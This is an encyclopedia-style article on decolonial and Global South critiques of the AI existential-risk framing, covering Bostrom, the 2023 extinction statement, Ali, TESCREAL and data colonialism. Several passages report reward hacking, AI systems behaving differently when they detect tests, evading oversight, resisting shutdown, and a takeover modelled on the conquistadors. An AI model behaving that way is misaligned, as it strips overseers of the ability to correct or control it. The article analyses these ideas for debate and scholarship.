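# Decolonial and Global South critiques of the AI existential risk framing

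## What is the AI existential risk framing, and who criticises it from the Global South?

The existential risk framing of artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that the most important danger from AI is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and that governments should build policy around preventing it. Philosophers and computer scientists, most of them in Britain and North America, developed this view. Since 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies have endorsed at least part of it. Its critics include scholars, workers and activists from Africa, Latin America and Asia, and researchers elsewhere who study the lasting effects of colonial rule. They argue that a small, wealthy group presents its own fears as humanity's, while the AI industry takes labour, minerals and land from poorer countries.

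### What counts as existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). For Bostrom, a risk is existential if it threatens to end Earth's intelligent life early, or to ruin for good most of what that life could have become. The second half makes the category wider than extinction. Bostrom sorts the possible catastrophes by how they relate to "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible:

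- **Extinction:** humanity dies out before it gets there.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never gets there, for example because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity gets there in a form that is bad beyond repair, for example because machines without consciousness have replaced people.
- **Later ruin** (Bostrom's "subsequent ruination"): humanity gets there with good prospects, then destroys them permanently.

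Bostrom's definition covers only permanent harm to humanity as a whole, so enormous disasters can fall outside it. In *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano (2007) puts the deaths that followed the European conquest of the Aztec, Maya, Caribbean and Inca regions at about 65 million in less than fifty years. Historians give widely varying estimates but agree that whole societies ended. Under Bostrom's definition, this was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity survived. Much of the later dispute over the word "existential" arises because the definition excludes disasters like this one.

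### From superintelligence to loss of control

The argument that AI poses an existential risk centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating it (quoted in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, 2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a recent version of the argument, which has roughly three steps.

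The first step is that AI could go quickly from human level to far above it, because AI systems help engineers build better AI systems, which are then more help with the next generation.

AI systems may also learn goals that their developers did not intend. Developers train AI largely by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, and developers can also reward the wrong thing. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an artificial agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. Alignment is the effort to prevent such mismatches by making AI systems act on the goals and values that people intend.

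The last step is that a system will usually achieve more of its goals, whatever they are, if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A system far cleverer than its makers might be able to gain those resources and prevent people from switching it off, and it would not need to hate anyone to do this. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with an anthill in a valley that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric dam.

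Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the last step claims too much. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals too, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about a well-known worry that an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused to do this and gave sensible reasons. The bank robbery argument is the better one, because a model's replies in conversation are weak evidence of how it will act on a task. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing, among other sources, the August 2026 reports on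 a hacking incident that involved AI agents, OpenAI and the company Hugging Face.

Superintelligence did not exist in late 2026, but the feedback loop in the first step had arguably begun. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, had become crucial to engineering new AI, according to Rendall and colleagues. The most advanced systems could often detect testing and sometimes behaved differently as a result. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was an even chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since shortened, and many experts now expect human-level general AI within a decade. A few maintain that it has already arrived.

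None of this settles how likely a catastrophe is. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers scenarios in which AI systems evade oversight and resist shutdown, but cautions that experts disagree widely about how likely these are.

### The 2023 extinction statement

The framing reached a mass audience on 30 May 2023 through a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", together with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that organised the statement, names the most prominent signatories, including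 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Meta's leaders did not sign, but the chief executives of three leading AI companies did: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

Among the first 50 signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, five have posts in China, including scientists at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. None lists a post in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. These counts are based on signatories' institutions, which are a poor guide to where people come from.

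The sentence is also weaker than the framing that critics attack. The signatories called reducing the risk of extinction one priority among several, not the priority that should determine all others. In the press release, the Center also called it crucial to address the harm that AI is already doing around the world. A critic can reply that politicians and journalists heard the stronger version anyway. That may be right, but it is a claim about how people received the statement, and it needs separate evidence.

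### Where the Global South is

"Global South" has largely replaced "Third World" as the name for the poorer, mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The "Global North" is the rich countries, chiefly in North America and Europe, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters. The division has little to do with the equator, since India and Mexico lie north of it but count as South, and Australia and New Zealand normally count as North.

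Some authors use "Global South" for a social position more than a place. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, finds "Souths" among marginalised people inside rich countries, and a "North" among the elites of poor ones. On this usage, a wealthy investor in Lagos belongs to the North and a badly paid content moderator in Texas belongs to the South. But if "South" means whoever the system oppresses, the claim that AI harms the South becomes true by definition, and no evidence could count against it.

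China is hard to classify under any usage of "Global South". In a White Paper of 17 June 2026, Beijing declared that China "will always be a member of the Global South". Xue Gong describes this claim as contested in *One Label, Two Languages and Three Fronts* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. India has left China out of its "Voice of the Global South" summits, although the January 2023 summit included 125 countries, according to Fortune (2023). China is also a major lender to developing countries, which owe it more than a quarter of their external debt, according to Gong. Mollema places China in the Global North.

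If China is counted as part of the Global South rather than the North, the Chinese scientists who signed the 2023 statement are Southern voices warning of extinction, and some of the world's most powerful AI companies are Southern. Any count of Southern opinion or Southern losses that includes China should therefore also show the result without it.

### Colonialism and coloniality

Colonialism is rule over territory. *On the Coloniality of Being*, by the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres, defines it as a political and economic relation in which one nation's sovereignty rests on the power of another. Nearly all of the formal European empires have ended. Quijano uses the term "coloniality" for the hierarchies of power, labour and knowledge that colonial rule created and that outlasted it.

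Quijano traces today's racial and economic hierarchies to the conquest of the Americas. The conquerors sorted people into races and assigned work accordingly, so race largely determined who earned wages and who lived as a serf or a slave. The empires later fell, but Quijano argues that most people at the bottom of the world economy still belong to groups that colonisers classified as inferior. He also argues that European thinkers saw Europe as the place where rational people study the world, and saw everyone else as part of what they studied. Europe's way of knowing then came to be treated as universal.

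Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, apply both halves of Quijano's theory to AI. They argue that stable, well-paid jobs cluster in Western technology hubs while precarious ones go to poorer countries, and that talk of AI as objective and universal makes Western assumptions look neutral. The argument about knowledge bears most directly on extinction warnings, since a warning in the name of "humanity" raises the question of who is speaking.

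Coloniality is a broad concept, which is a difficulty as well as a strength. Maldonado-Torres finds it in books, academic standards, common sense and people's self-images, and remarks that modern people breathe it in every day. If it is everywhere, finding it in the AI industry does not by itself distinguish that industry from any other. Decolonial critics, who trace present arrangements and ideas to colonial rule and seek to undo what remains of it, have to show in each case which arrangement they mean and how it came about.

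### Five claims that often travel together

Critics of the existential risk framing make at least five separate claims, often in the same paragraph. Singh and Vale make versions of the first four in one short essay, *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*.

1. **The framing universalises an elite's fear.** People in a few rich places worry about superintelligence and speak as if everyone did. The history of the idea bears on this, and so do surveys of what people elsewhere think.
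2. **It hides exploitation.** Talk of future machines keeps the people who label data, and the communities near mines and data centres, out of sight. Researchers can document wages and pollution. That extinction talk is what conceals them is harder to establish.
3. **It diverts attention and resources.** This is the displacement claim: that concern about extinction reduces the attention, money or regulation available for harms already happening. It is not enough that the two could compete. Someone has to find the money or the laws that moved.
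4. **It misranks risks.** Even if extinction is possible, harms already under way in the Global South should come first. This depends partly on probabilities and partly on how much weight future people should have against people alive now.
5. **It gives power to the wrong people.** If the great danger is superintelligence, the obvious experts are the companies trying to build it, and they end up advising on their own regulation.

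The claims are logically independent of one another. A fear can belong to an elite and still be well founded, so proving the first claim would not settle the dispute between Thorstad and Rendall and colleagues. The fourth claim, however, depends on how that dispute is resolved. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is negligible, the misranking follows almost immediately. If the chance is one in ten, critics need an argument about justice that still holds at those odds. Each claim therefore needs its own test, and the tests follow in turn below.

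### The critics, 2019 to 2026

The critique is older than the 2023 statement, and much of the early work was not about extinction. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who gave "data colonialism" their own meaning, wrote about companies that take data on human life for profit. Syed Mustafa Ali, who linked talk of AI apocalypse to a crisis of whiteness, was an early exception. The two lines of argument have since merged, which helps to explain why critics so often present the five claims as one.

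Some of the critics live outside the Global South. Mollema wrote from Utrecht, Singh from Edinburgh and Vale from Leiden, and Muldoon and Wu describe themselves as researchers in Australian and British institutions. This doesn't make their arguments worse, but a scholar in Europe criticising the framing on behalf of the South is not evidence of what people in Nairobi or Manila think about it.

- **2019:** Syed Mustafa Ali; Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias; Michael Kwet; Paola Ricaurte
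- **2020:** Abeba Birhane; Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac
- **2021:** Rachel Adams
- **About 2021:** Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale
- **2022:** Achille Mbembe
- **2023:** James Muldoon and Boxi Wu
- **2024:** Warmhold Mollema; Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres
- **2025:** Karen Hao
- **2026:** AI Impact Summit, New Delhi

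## Does extinction talk present one group's fears as everyone's?

People who warn of extinction from AI usually speak for "us" or for "humanity". In 2023 the American news programme Democracy Now! asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quote the exchange to show how the AI safety field ranks harms. Tegmark's point about extinction is hard to dispute, but several critics argue that the experience of a few people has shaped how this threat to everyone is described and how urgent it seems.

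### Ali on whose world is ending

Syed Mustafa Ali, of the Open University in Britain, gives the most ambitious version of the argument. Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, responds to Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. Geraci used the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular books in which robotics and AI researchers promise that intelligent machines will build a paradise and that people will later escape their bodies by uploading their minds. Geraci thought these books gave scientific form to Jewish and Christian hopes. Ali's first objection is to the word "our" in Geraci's phrase "our traditionally religious concerns".

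Ali uses "the world" to mean the global order that Europeans began to build with Columbus's voyages in 1492, not the planet or the human species. That order has the West at its centre and everyone else at its edge. On this reading, someone at the centre who foresees the end of the world may be foreseeing the end of that order.

Ali then introduces "White Crisis", a situation in which non-white people increasingly challenge white dominance and those who count as white grow anxious. Such crises recur, and Ali's examples include Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920) and Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* (2017). Ali also borrows the geographer Alastair Bonnett's observation that in late nineteenth- and early twentieth-century Britain, white supremacism was most open in the same period that people talked most about white decline.

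Ali argues that the same mixture of doom and triumph appears in AI, where people present one technology as both a threat to human existence and the source of superabundance. Ali traces this mixture back through Christian history to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three ages, the last of them spiritual. Columbus held similar views and hoped to take Jerusalem from the Muslims.

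The last step depends on an unusual sense of "algorithmic racism". Ali uses the algorithm as a metaphor for a procedure that repeatedly produces the same ranking in new terms, not as a reference to biased software. In Ali's account, colonisers placed the "human" European above the "subhuman" rest. As the people below won recognition as human, the "transhuman", or technologically enhanced person, became the new top rank, above the merely human. Ali concludes that AI apocalypticism, including talk of existential risk, is a strategy, "perhaps merely rhetorical", for maintaining white dominance as it is challenged.

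Ali's confidence varies. In the abstract, Ali says readers should understand the matter this way, but in the body Ali only explores the possibility and says that White Crisis contributes to these ideas without being their sole cause. Yet Ali concludes that the plausibility of Apocalyptic AI should be judged politically, not scientifically. That goes too far, because whether a machine could escape human control depends partly on how the machine works.

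Ali's own notes weaken the historical argument. Following the historian Norman Cohn, Ali also finds Joachim's three ages in Hegel, Comte's positivism and Marxism. Marxism inspired many anti-colonial movements, so an idea's descent from Joachim doesn't by itself show that it defends white dominance. Ali also doesn't show how warnings of extinction would keep any group dominant. There is evidence that the movement's membership is narrow, including a 2017 magazine feature on the people guarding Earth against such threats, with a photograph of six white Europeans. That is good reason to suspect a narrow view, but it doesn't establish a strategy for preserving white dominance. The theory also has trouble accounting for the Chinese scientists who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Ali acknowledges that people of many backgrounds take part but replies that the community is still white-dominated.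 This is a fair description, but it leaves unclear what evidence would count against the theory.

The point about "the world" is stronger, and others have made it without reference to AI. *Racialization and Racism*, a collection from the geography journal *Society and Space*, includes an article on ecological disaster in the American popular imagination. The article argues that popular stories of ecological disaster set the apocalypse in the present or future, and so leave out the people for whom it has already happened.

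In *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, Ali (2024) disagrees with Yarden Katz, whose book *Artificial Whiteness* treats AI as a tool of white supremacy and an ideology that changes shape as whiteness does. Ali proposes that AI *is* white supremacy in a new form, which makes it doubtful that anyone could decolonise it. Ali borrows from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi party member, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when the law does not apply. Ali calls this position the "God-spot" and argues that whiteness is trying to occupy it by turning into AI, which could then monitor people, sort them and even exterminate them.

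In the later work, Ali does not think AI is harmless. Ali's 2024 essay rejects Dan McQuillan's suggestion that AI is closer to a supercharged bureaucracy than to an apocalyptic technology, and it ends with the "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the background of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Ali and the people who signed the extinction statement both expect a dangerous confrontation, but they disagree about who the enemy is. China is again a problem for the theory. Ali's example of power above the law is the obstruction of a treaty on autonomous weapons by states such as the United States and China, and if "whiteness" covers China's part in this, the word has come to mean power in general.

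### Hanson's refuge and two ways to read it

In their article *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'* (2020), which covers catastrophes of all kinds, Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury argue that many writers on the end of the world plan to rebuild existing power structures afterwards and treat people of colour as a means of doing so. Davidson cites them in *The Apocalypse from Below* (2024) for the related point that talk of the world ending through climate change often expresses the fears of prosperous people in the Global North and sidelines environmentalists in the South.

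Their sharpest accusation concerns a 2008 book chapter in which the American economist Robin Hanson considered how a hundred or so survivors of a near-extinction might start again. A group that small could not run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, so they might have to hunt and gather first. Hanson therefore thought it "might make sense to stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", along with their tools. They would need to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully" until it was time to leave. Planners could perhaps rotate them in from a protected region where they lived simply, to keep their skills fresh.

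Mitchell and Chaudhury write that Hanson "quite literally" suggests imprisoning and enslaving living people of colour so that whiteness can regenerate. Hanson replies that the plan was to hire skilled people and pay them enough that they would agree, as a hiker might hire a local guide. Hanson adds that the race of the survivors mattered little, and asks how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

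Hanson is right to reject the main charge, that of slavery. The passage doesn't mention force, and "disciplined" most naturally describes the patience of the people in the refuge, not treatment by guards. "Quite literally" is plainly wrong. But the passage doesn't mention wages or consent either, and Hanson added both only in the reply. It discusses foragers, along with their tools, as part of a shelter's stock in a plan written by other people. It also assumes that survivors would want to move from foraging back to farming and then industry. Mitchell and Chaudhury could have made that criticism without alleging slavery, and it would have been hard to answer.

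The example is also only loosely related to AI. A refuge might help against a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but it would be poor protection from a superintelligence. Hanson has also long doubted that AI will suddenly take over.

### The eugenics genealogy

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement both now criticise, trace the origins of the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their 2024 paper by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the values behind much of this goal go back to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They also argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use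 the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping outlooks. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope that humans and their successors will spread through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists are a community that tries to reason better, effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

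The best-documented link to eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Silva and Oduro add that the bundle relies on ideas about IQ that the early eugenicists developed. How damaging this is depends on what "eugenics" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) entry points out that the word recalls forced sterilisation and Nazi mass murder, while its literal meaning, "good birth", describes something most parents hope for. Evidence that transhumanists want people to live longer and think better shows eugenics only in the mild sense, and the serious accusation needs evidence of contempt for particular groups.

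In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of the analysis. Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite pause, disagree about nearly everything in AI policy. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but are not transhumanists. Globaia, an organisation that published a digest of the paper, includes the same caution and adds that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideas.

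Brennan also argues that the real dispute is about facts. Whatever their philosophy, people will worry more about AI than about climate change if they think AI may kill everyone within thirty years, and not otherwise. This is mostly right, but philosophy matters more as the probability of extinction falls. If the chance is one in ten, ordinary concern for people now alive is reason enough to act, but if it is one in a billion, only a theory that gives enormous weight to future people could make AI a priority.

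Gebru and Torres mainly criticize the people who want to build AGI. Someone who wants to prevent AGI from being built can accept their whole account of its intellectual origins. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and is therefore closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on policy.

### What an idea's origins can prove

An idea's origins do not make it false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered the statistical methods of correlation and regression. Epidemiologists use those methods every day, and nobody proposes to drop them because of Galton's politics, since anyone can check that they work. Careful critics avoid the mistake of inferring that AI cannot cause extinction because the first people who believed it could were white or wealthy.

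The origin of a claim matters more when people have to take the claim on trust. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so estimates of the danger depend heavily on the forecasters' judgement, and it is reasonable to ask how they formed it. Agreement within a close community is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the errors of a hundred forecasters correlate at 0.5 because they read the same books and talk to the same friends. Their average estimate is then only as reliable as the average of about two independent ones, because *n* equally correlated estimates are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.5) independent ones. The figure of 0.5 is invented, but even a modest correlation makes a large group's average much less reliable than it would be if the estimates were independent.

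The critique from origins was strongest when the case for concern consisted mostly of thought experiments. It has weakened now that researchers of any background can examine cases where AI systems broke rules in pursuit of reward, or behaved differently because they detected a test. It still has some force against estimates of the probability of extinction, which nobody can derive from such cases.

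People's backgrounds also help to explain which AI dangers they put on the agenda. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a blunt explanation from the AI ethics community, which is that AI will hurt nearly everybody else before it hurts the elites. A rich engineer in San Francisco has little to fear from a welfare algorithm or a faulty face-recognition match. Extinction is one of the few AI harms that would affect such a person, so they are likely to notice it. This explanation doesn't require a plot to preserve white supremacy, and the danger could still be real. Whether people elsewhere share the fear is a separate question that surveys would have to answer.

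### Whose safety, whose values

Silva and Oduro tried to measure whose harm counts in AI safety research. They started from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the white bourgeois man as if he were the human being in general. They reasoned that if AI safety had inherited this habit, its researchers would treat racial harm as "bias" rather than as a safety issue. To test this, they used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and stated in advance which results would count against their hypothesis.

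Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers over those years, overtaking ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in safety terms.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. The models had to give each paper a single main field. Research on discrimination counted as ethics, while safety meant misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, so a paper centred on racial harm would nearly always land in ethics. Abstracts are also short and technical, and only 11% of those in safety mention harm to society. Still, eight is few even among those roughly 240 papers. The finding about vocabulary is less open to this objection because it concerns how race-focused papers describe the harm, whichever field the models gave them.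 The study shows a real division of labour but not that contempt produced it, since a specialist in preventing engineered pandemics may leave race out of an abstract because the paper is about something else, as a bridge engineer does.

*Culture in the Code* (2026) makes a related criticism, that aligning AI with "human" values often means aligning it with Western ones. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 alignment papers, concludes that researchers have not examined closely enough what human values are, or whose values AI should follow. This complaint is not only a decolonial one. *Position* (2025) lists earlier critics, including Alexey Turchin, who doubts that "human values" exist as a single object.

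The way AI systems are trained shows why the worry is reasonable. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that gives every answer a score. The standard formula sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where *r* is the score. If 60% of raters prefer A, its score ends up about 0.4 higher than B's. A system that simply maximises the score will then give answer A every time, even though 40% of raters preferred B. Developers usually add a penalty that reduces this effect. But the score doesn't record who disagreed or why, and if most raters come from one culture, the minority view among them may be the view of most people in the world.

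Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, argue that adding more groups to the average would not solve the problem. People form preferences under unequal conditions, and a category such as "Global South users" hides differences within it: a well-paid urban technology worker and a content moderator with insecure work may have little in common besides nationality. Zhang and Lu would give more say to people more exposed to AI's harms. Their short conference paper does not explain how to turn this into a training method, and they admit that it is more a critique than a plan.

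The charge is much weaker against the extinction framing in particular, because its universal claim is minimal, roughly that almost nobody wants a machine to kill them. Researchers who worry about loss of control mostly want a system that does not deceive its operators, seize resources or resist shutdown. People who disagree about religion, family and property can still all want that.

The existential risk framing also includes claims about what humanity is for, and the false universalism that Ali, Mitchell and Chaudhury look for in the fear of extinction is easier to find in these. Bostrom, for instance, counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a humanity that lived contentedly for a million years without approaching the technological limit would have suffered one, though many people would call it a success.

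### Apocalypse from below

Davidson collects a long tradition of visions of the end of the world among people without power, which complicates the critique. Such visions inspired slave revolts, including Nat Turner's in 1831. The Trinidadian historian C. L. R. James read the Book of Revelation as the work of a man whose country Rome had conquered and who dreamed of Rome's ruin. In W. E. B. Du Bois's story "The Comet", a disaster destroys New York, and a Black man can eat in a hotel that would have turned him away. Many of these writers also believe the catastrophe has already happened once, as when the Indigenous theorist Nick Estes says that "Indigenous people are post-apocalyptic".

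Davidson judges apocalyptic politics as just war theory judges wars, by its causes, conduct and aims. Davidson argues that the judgment about causes depends on who is speaking. When normal politics offers an oppressed group no way out, imagining the end of the whole order describes the group's situation accurately and opens possibilities it otherwise lacks. Powerful people already have possibilities, and when they announce an apocalypse, they make their own choices look like necessities. Davidson's examples of this "apocalypse from above" range from colonial conquerors and the Nazis to Silicon Valley billionaires who say that escaping to bunkers or space colonies is the only way to survive nuclear war or misaligned AI.

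Davidson's idea applies uncomfortably well to the company heads who signed the 2023 statement. They warned of extinction from a technology that their own firms were building, and unlike almost everyone else, they could have stopped building it. The usual defence is that a less careful competitor would carry on. That may be true, but in this defence a decision by powerful people appears as a historical force beyond their control, which is the kind of reasoning Davidson has in mind. The criticism applies much less well to academics and campaigners who call for a halt, since they are demanding that someone make a choice.

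Davidson's test is a way to judge how a prediction of apocalypse is used politically, not whether it will come true. An accurate prediction can still be used badly. The test also doesn't limit the fear of AI to elites, since any movement can take up an image of catastrophe, and what matters in Davidson's scheme is which movement does. If data workers in Nairobi organised around the danger of uncontrollable AI, theirs could be an apocalypse from below.

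### Conquest as a precedent

People who take the danger of AI takeover seriously also cite colonial history as evidence. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked at the conquerors of Mexico and Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each began with a tiny force and a technological lead that was real but not overwhelming, and within years controlled places far larger than that force seemed able to hold. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI might not need to be vastly more capable than humans to take over.

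Three successes are weak evidence of how often such attempts fail, and many European expeditions did fail. Epidemics also caused much of the damage in the Americas. Cortés beat the Aztecs with the help of thousands of Indigenous allies, above all from Tlaxcala, who far outnumbered his few hundred Spaniards and fought for reasons of their own. His reliance on them weakens the picture of an irresistible superior mind, but it arguably makes the analogy more worrying, because an AI system could also exploit rivalries between governments or companies that each hoped to use it.

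An opposite reading is that the fear reflects what the fearful have done to others. H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) openly likens the Martian invasion to the destruction of the Aboriginal Tasmanians by European settlers. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang applied a similar thought to AI in a 2017 essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Chiang took up Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. He argued that technology companies already behave like this, pursuing growth regardless of the harm to everyone else, and that their executives imagine a superintelligence as a company without restraint because that is the kind of power they know.

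This is plausible as psychology but much weaker as a reason to dismiss the danger, since the argument that most goals are easier to reach with more resources does not depend on who first felt afraid. Chiang's comparison with corporations can even support the worry. Corporations do great damage in pursuit of narrow targets even though the people in them have consciences and answer to courts, so a more capable system with neither constraint is hardly reassuring. People who use the conquest analogy treat the conquered as an illustration of what might happen to "us". They seldom consider that many descendants of the conquered are alive and could say what resistance, alliance and survival under a stronger power involved.

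## Is the AI industry colonial, or is that a metaphor?

Nick Couldry, of the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, of the State University of New York at Oswego, argue that the technology industry is colonial in more than a metaphorical sense. In their view, companies that gather data about human life for profit have begun a new stage of colonialism, which they call data colonialism. Writers who compare an AI takeover with the conquest of Mexico, by contrast, know that they are drawing an analogy. If Couldry and Mejias are right, some of the people warning about extinction run colonial enterprises. It is less clear what the word "colonial" adds to complaints about wages, privacy and pollution if it is only a metaphor.

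### Data in place of land

Couldry and Mejías (2026), in *Colonialismo de datos*, tell the story of Lobengula, king of the northern Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe. When Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company ran telegraph wires across Ndebele land in the late nineteenth century, Lobengula's advisers thought the white men planned to tie up the king with the wires. Their suspicion was justified. The company went to war with the Ndebele in 1893, using the theft of copper wire as one pretext, and put down further risings in 1896. The telegraph helped it move troops and send warnings. By 1930, European immigrants made up 5% of the population and held about half the land.

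The story suits their theory because the conqueror was a company that brought a new technology with it. In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of extractive elites, and a mindset that justifies the seizure. They think both apply to AI companies. Developers treat almost everything that artists, musicians and writers create as free material for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Data centres also consume land and natural resources. Couldry (2023), in *AI as knowledge capture and colonial landgrab*, had already described AI as the latest in a long series of land grabs, with all human communication as its territory.

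The colonial mindset is clearest in what people claim is free to take. European colonisers often declared inhabited land to be *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody. The legal scholar Julie Cohen has compared this with the way companies and governments treat data as if it were just there to be collected. Couldry and Mejias add that colonisers claimed to bring progress, science and salvation, and they find the same tone in slogans such as "AI for Social Good".

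Couldry and Mejias mean the term "data colonialism" literally, and argued for it in a 2018 article and in their 2019 book *The Costs of Connection*. Other researchers had introduced the term in 2016 as a metaphor, and relied on capitalism for the explanation. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2021) reply that colonial extraction could be a real feature of today's economy in either of two senses. On the modest reading, colonial rule left some countries in a weak position, and technology companies benefit from it. Their example is Free Basics, a Facebook programme that gave people in Africa and elsewhere free access to a limited set of websites. On the bold reading, which they prefer, the taking of data is itself a new seizure of resources, on a par with the one that began European colonialism.

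On the bold reading, companies can colonise people in Paris as well as Nairobi, because they can turn anyone's life into data. Couldry and Mejias accept this, though they expect worse effects where the new colonialism overlaps with the old. They also accept that data colonialism has two centres, China and the West. That would make a Chinese company that profits from data about its customers in Shanghai a coloniser too, and many people would ask what the word still excludes.

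Copying data also differs from seizing land, because a farmer who loses a field to a settler can no longer farm it, while a photographer whose pictures a company copies still has them. Any loss comes later, for example when the company sells a product that competes with the photographer, or when an insurer uses personal records to raise someone's premium. These losses can be serious, but critics have to demonstrate them case by case, and calling the copying a land grab makes it sound as if they already have.

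### The Requerimiento and the "Accept" button

In their best-known comparison, Couldry and Mejias liken clicking "Accept" under a website's terms and conditions to the Requerimiento, a legal text that Spanish expeditions in the Americas carried from 1513. A Spaniard read it aloud to Indigenous people, usually in a language they did not know. It required them to accept the rule of Spain and the superiority of the Catholic Church, or face dispossession and enslavement. Couldry and Mejias make the comparison in their books, including *Data Grab* (Mejias and Couldry, 2024).

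The two procedures do share a structure. The stronger party writes the terms alone, in a form the weaker party cannot follow. A formal act, the reading or the click, then counts as agreement, and the stronger party treats whatever it takes afterwards as lawfully taken. Few people read the terms they click to accept, and fewer could negotiate them.

The consequences of refusal are very different. Indigenous people who rejected the Requerimiento faced war. Someone who rejects a website's terms loses the use of the website, which can do serious harm if a school or employer requires it, but is nothing like enslavement. Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, raises another difficulty in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* (2026). People under direct colonial rule could hardly miss their subordination, while the harvesting of data is mostly invisible to the people it affects, who often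 have to learn of it from someone else.

The comparison with the Spanish conquest understates one problem with AI, the lack of consent. The Spaniards at least pretended to ask for it. Developers trained language models largely on text copied from the web, and most of the people who wrote it never accepted any terms that mentioned AI. *Terra nullius* ("nobody's land") is a closer parallel, because a developer who regards public text as unowned has no reason to ask permission.

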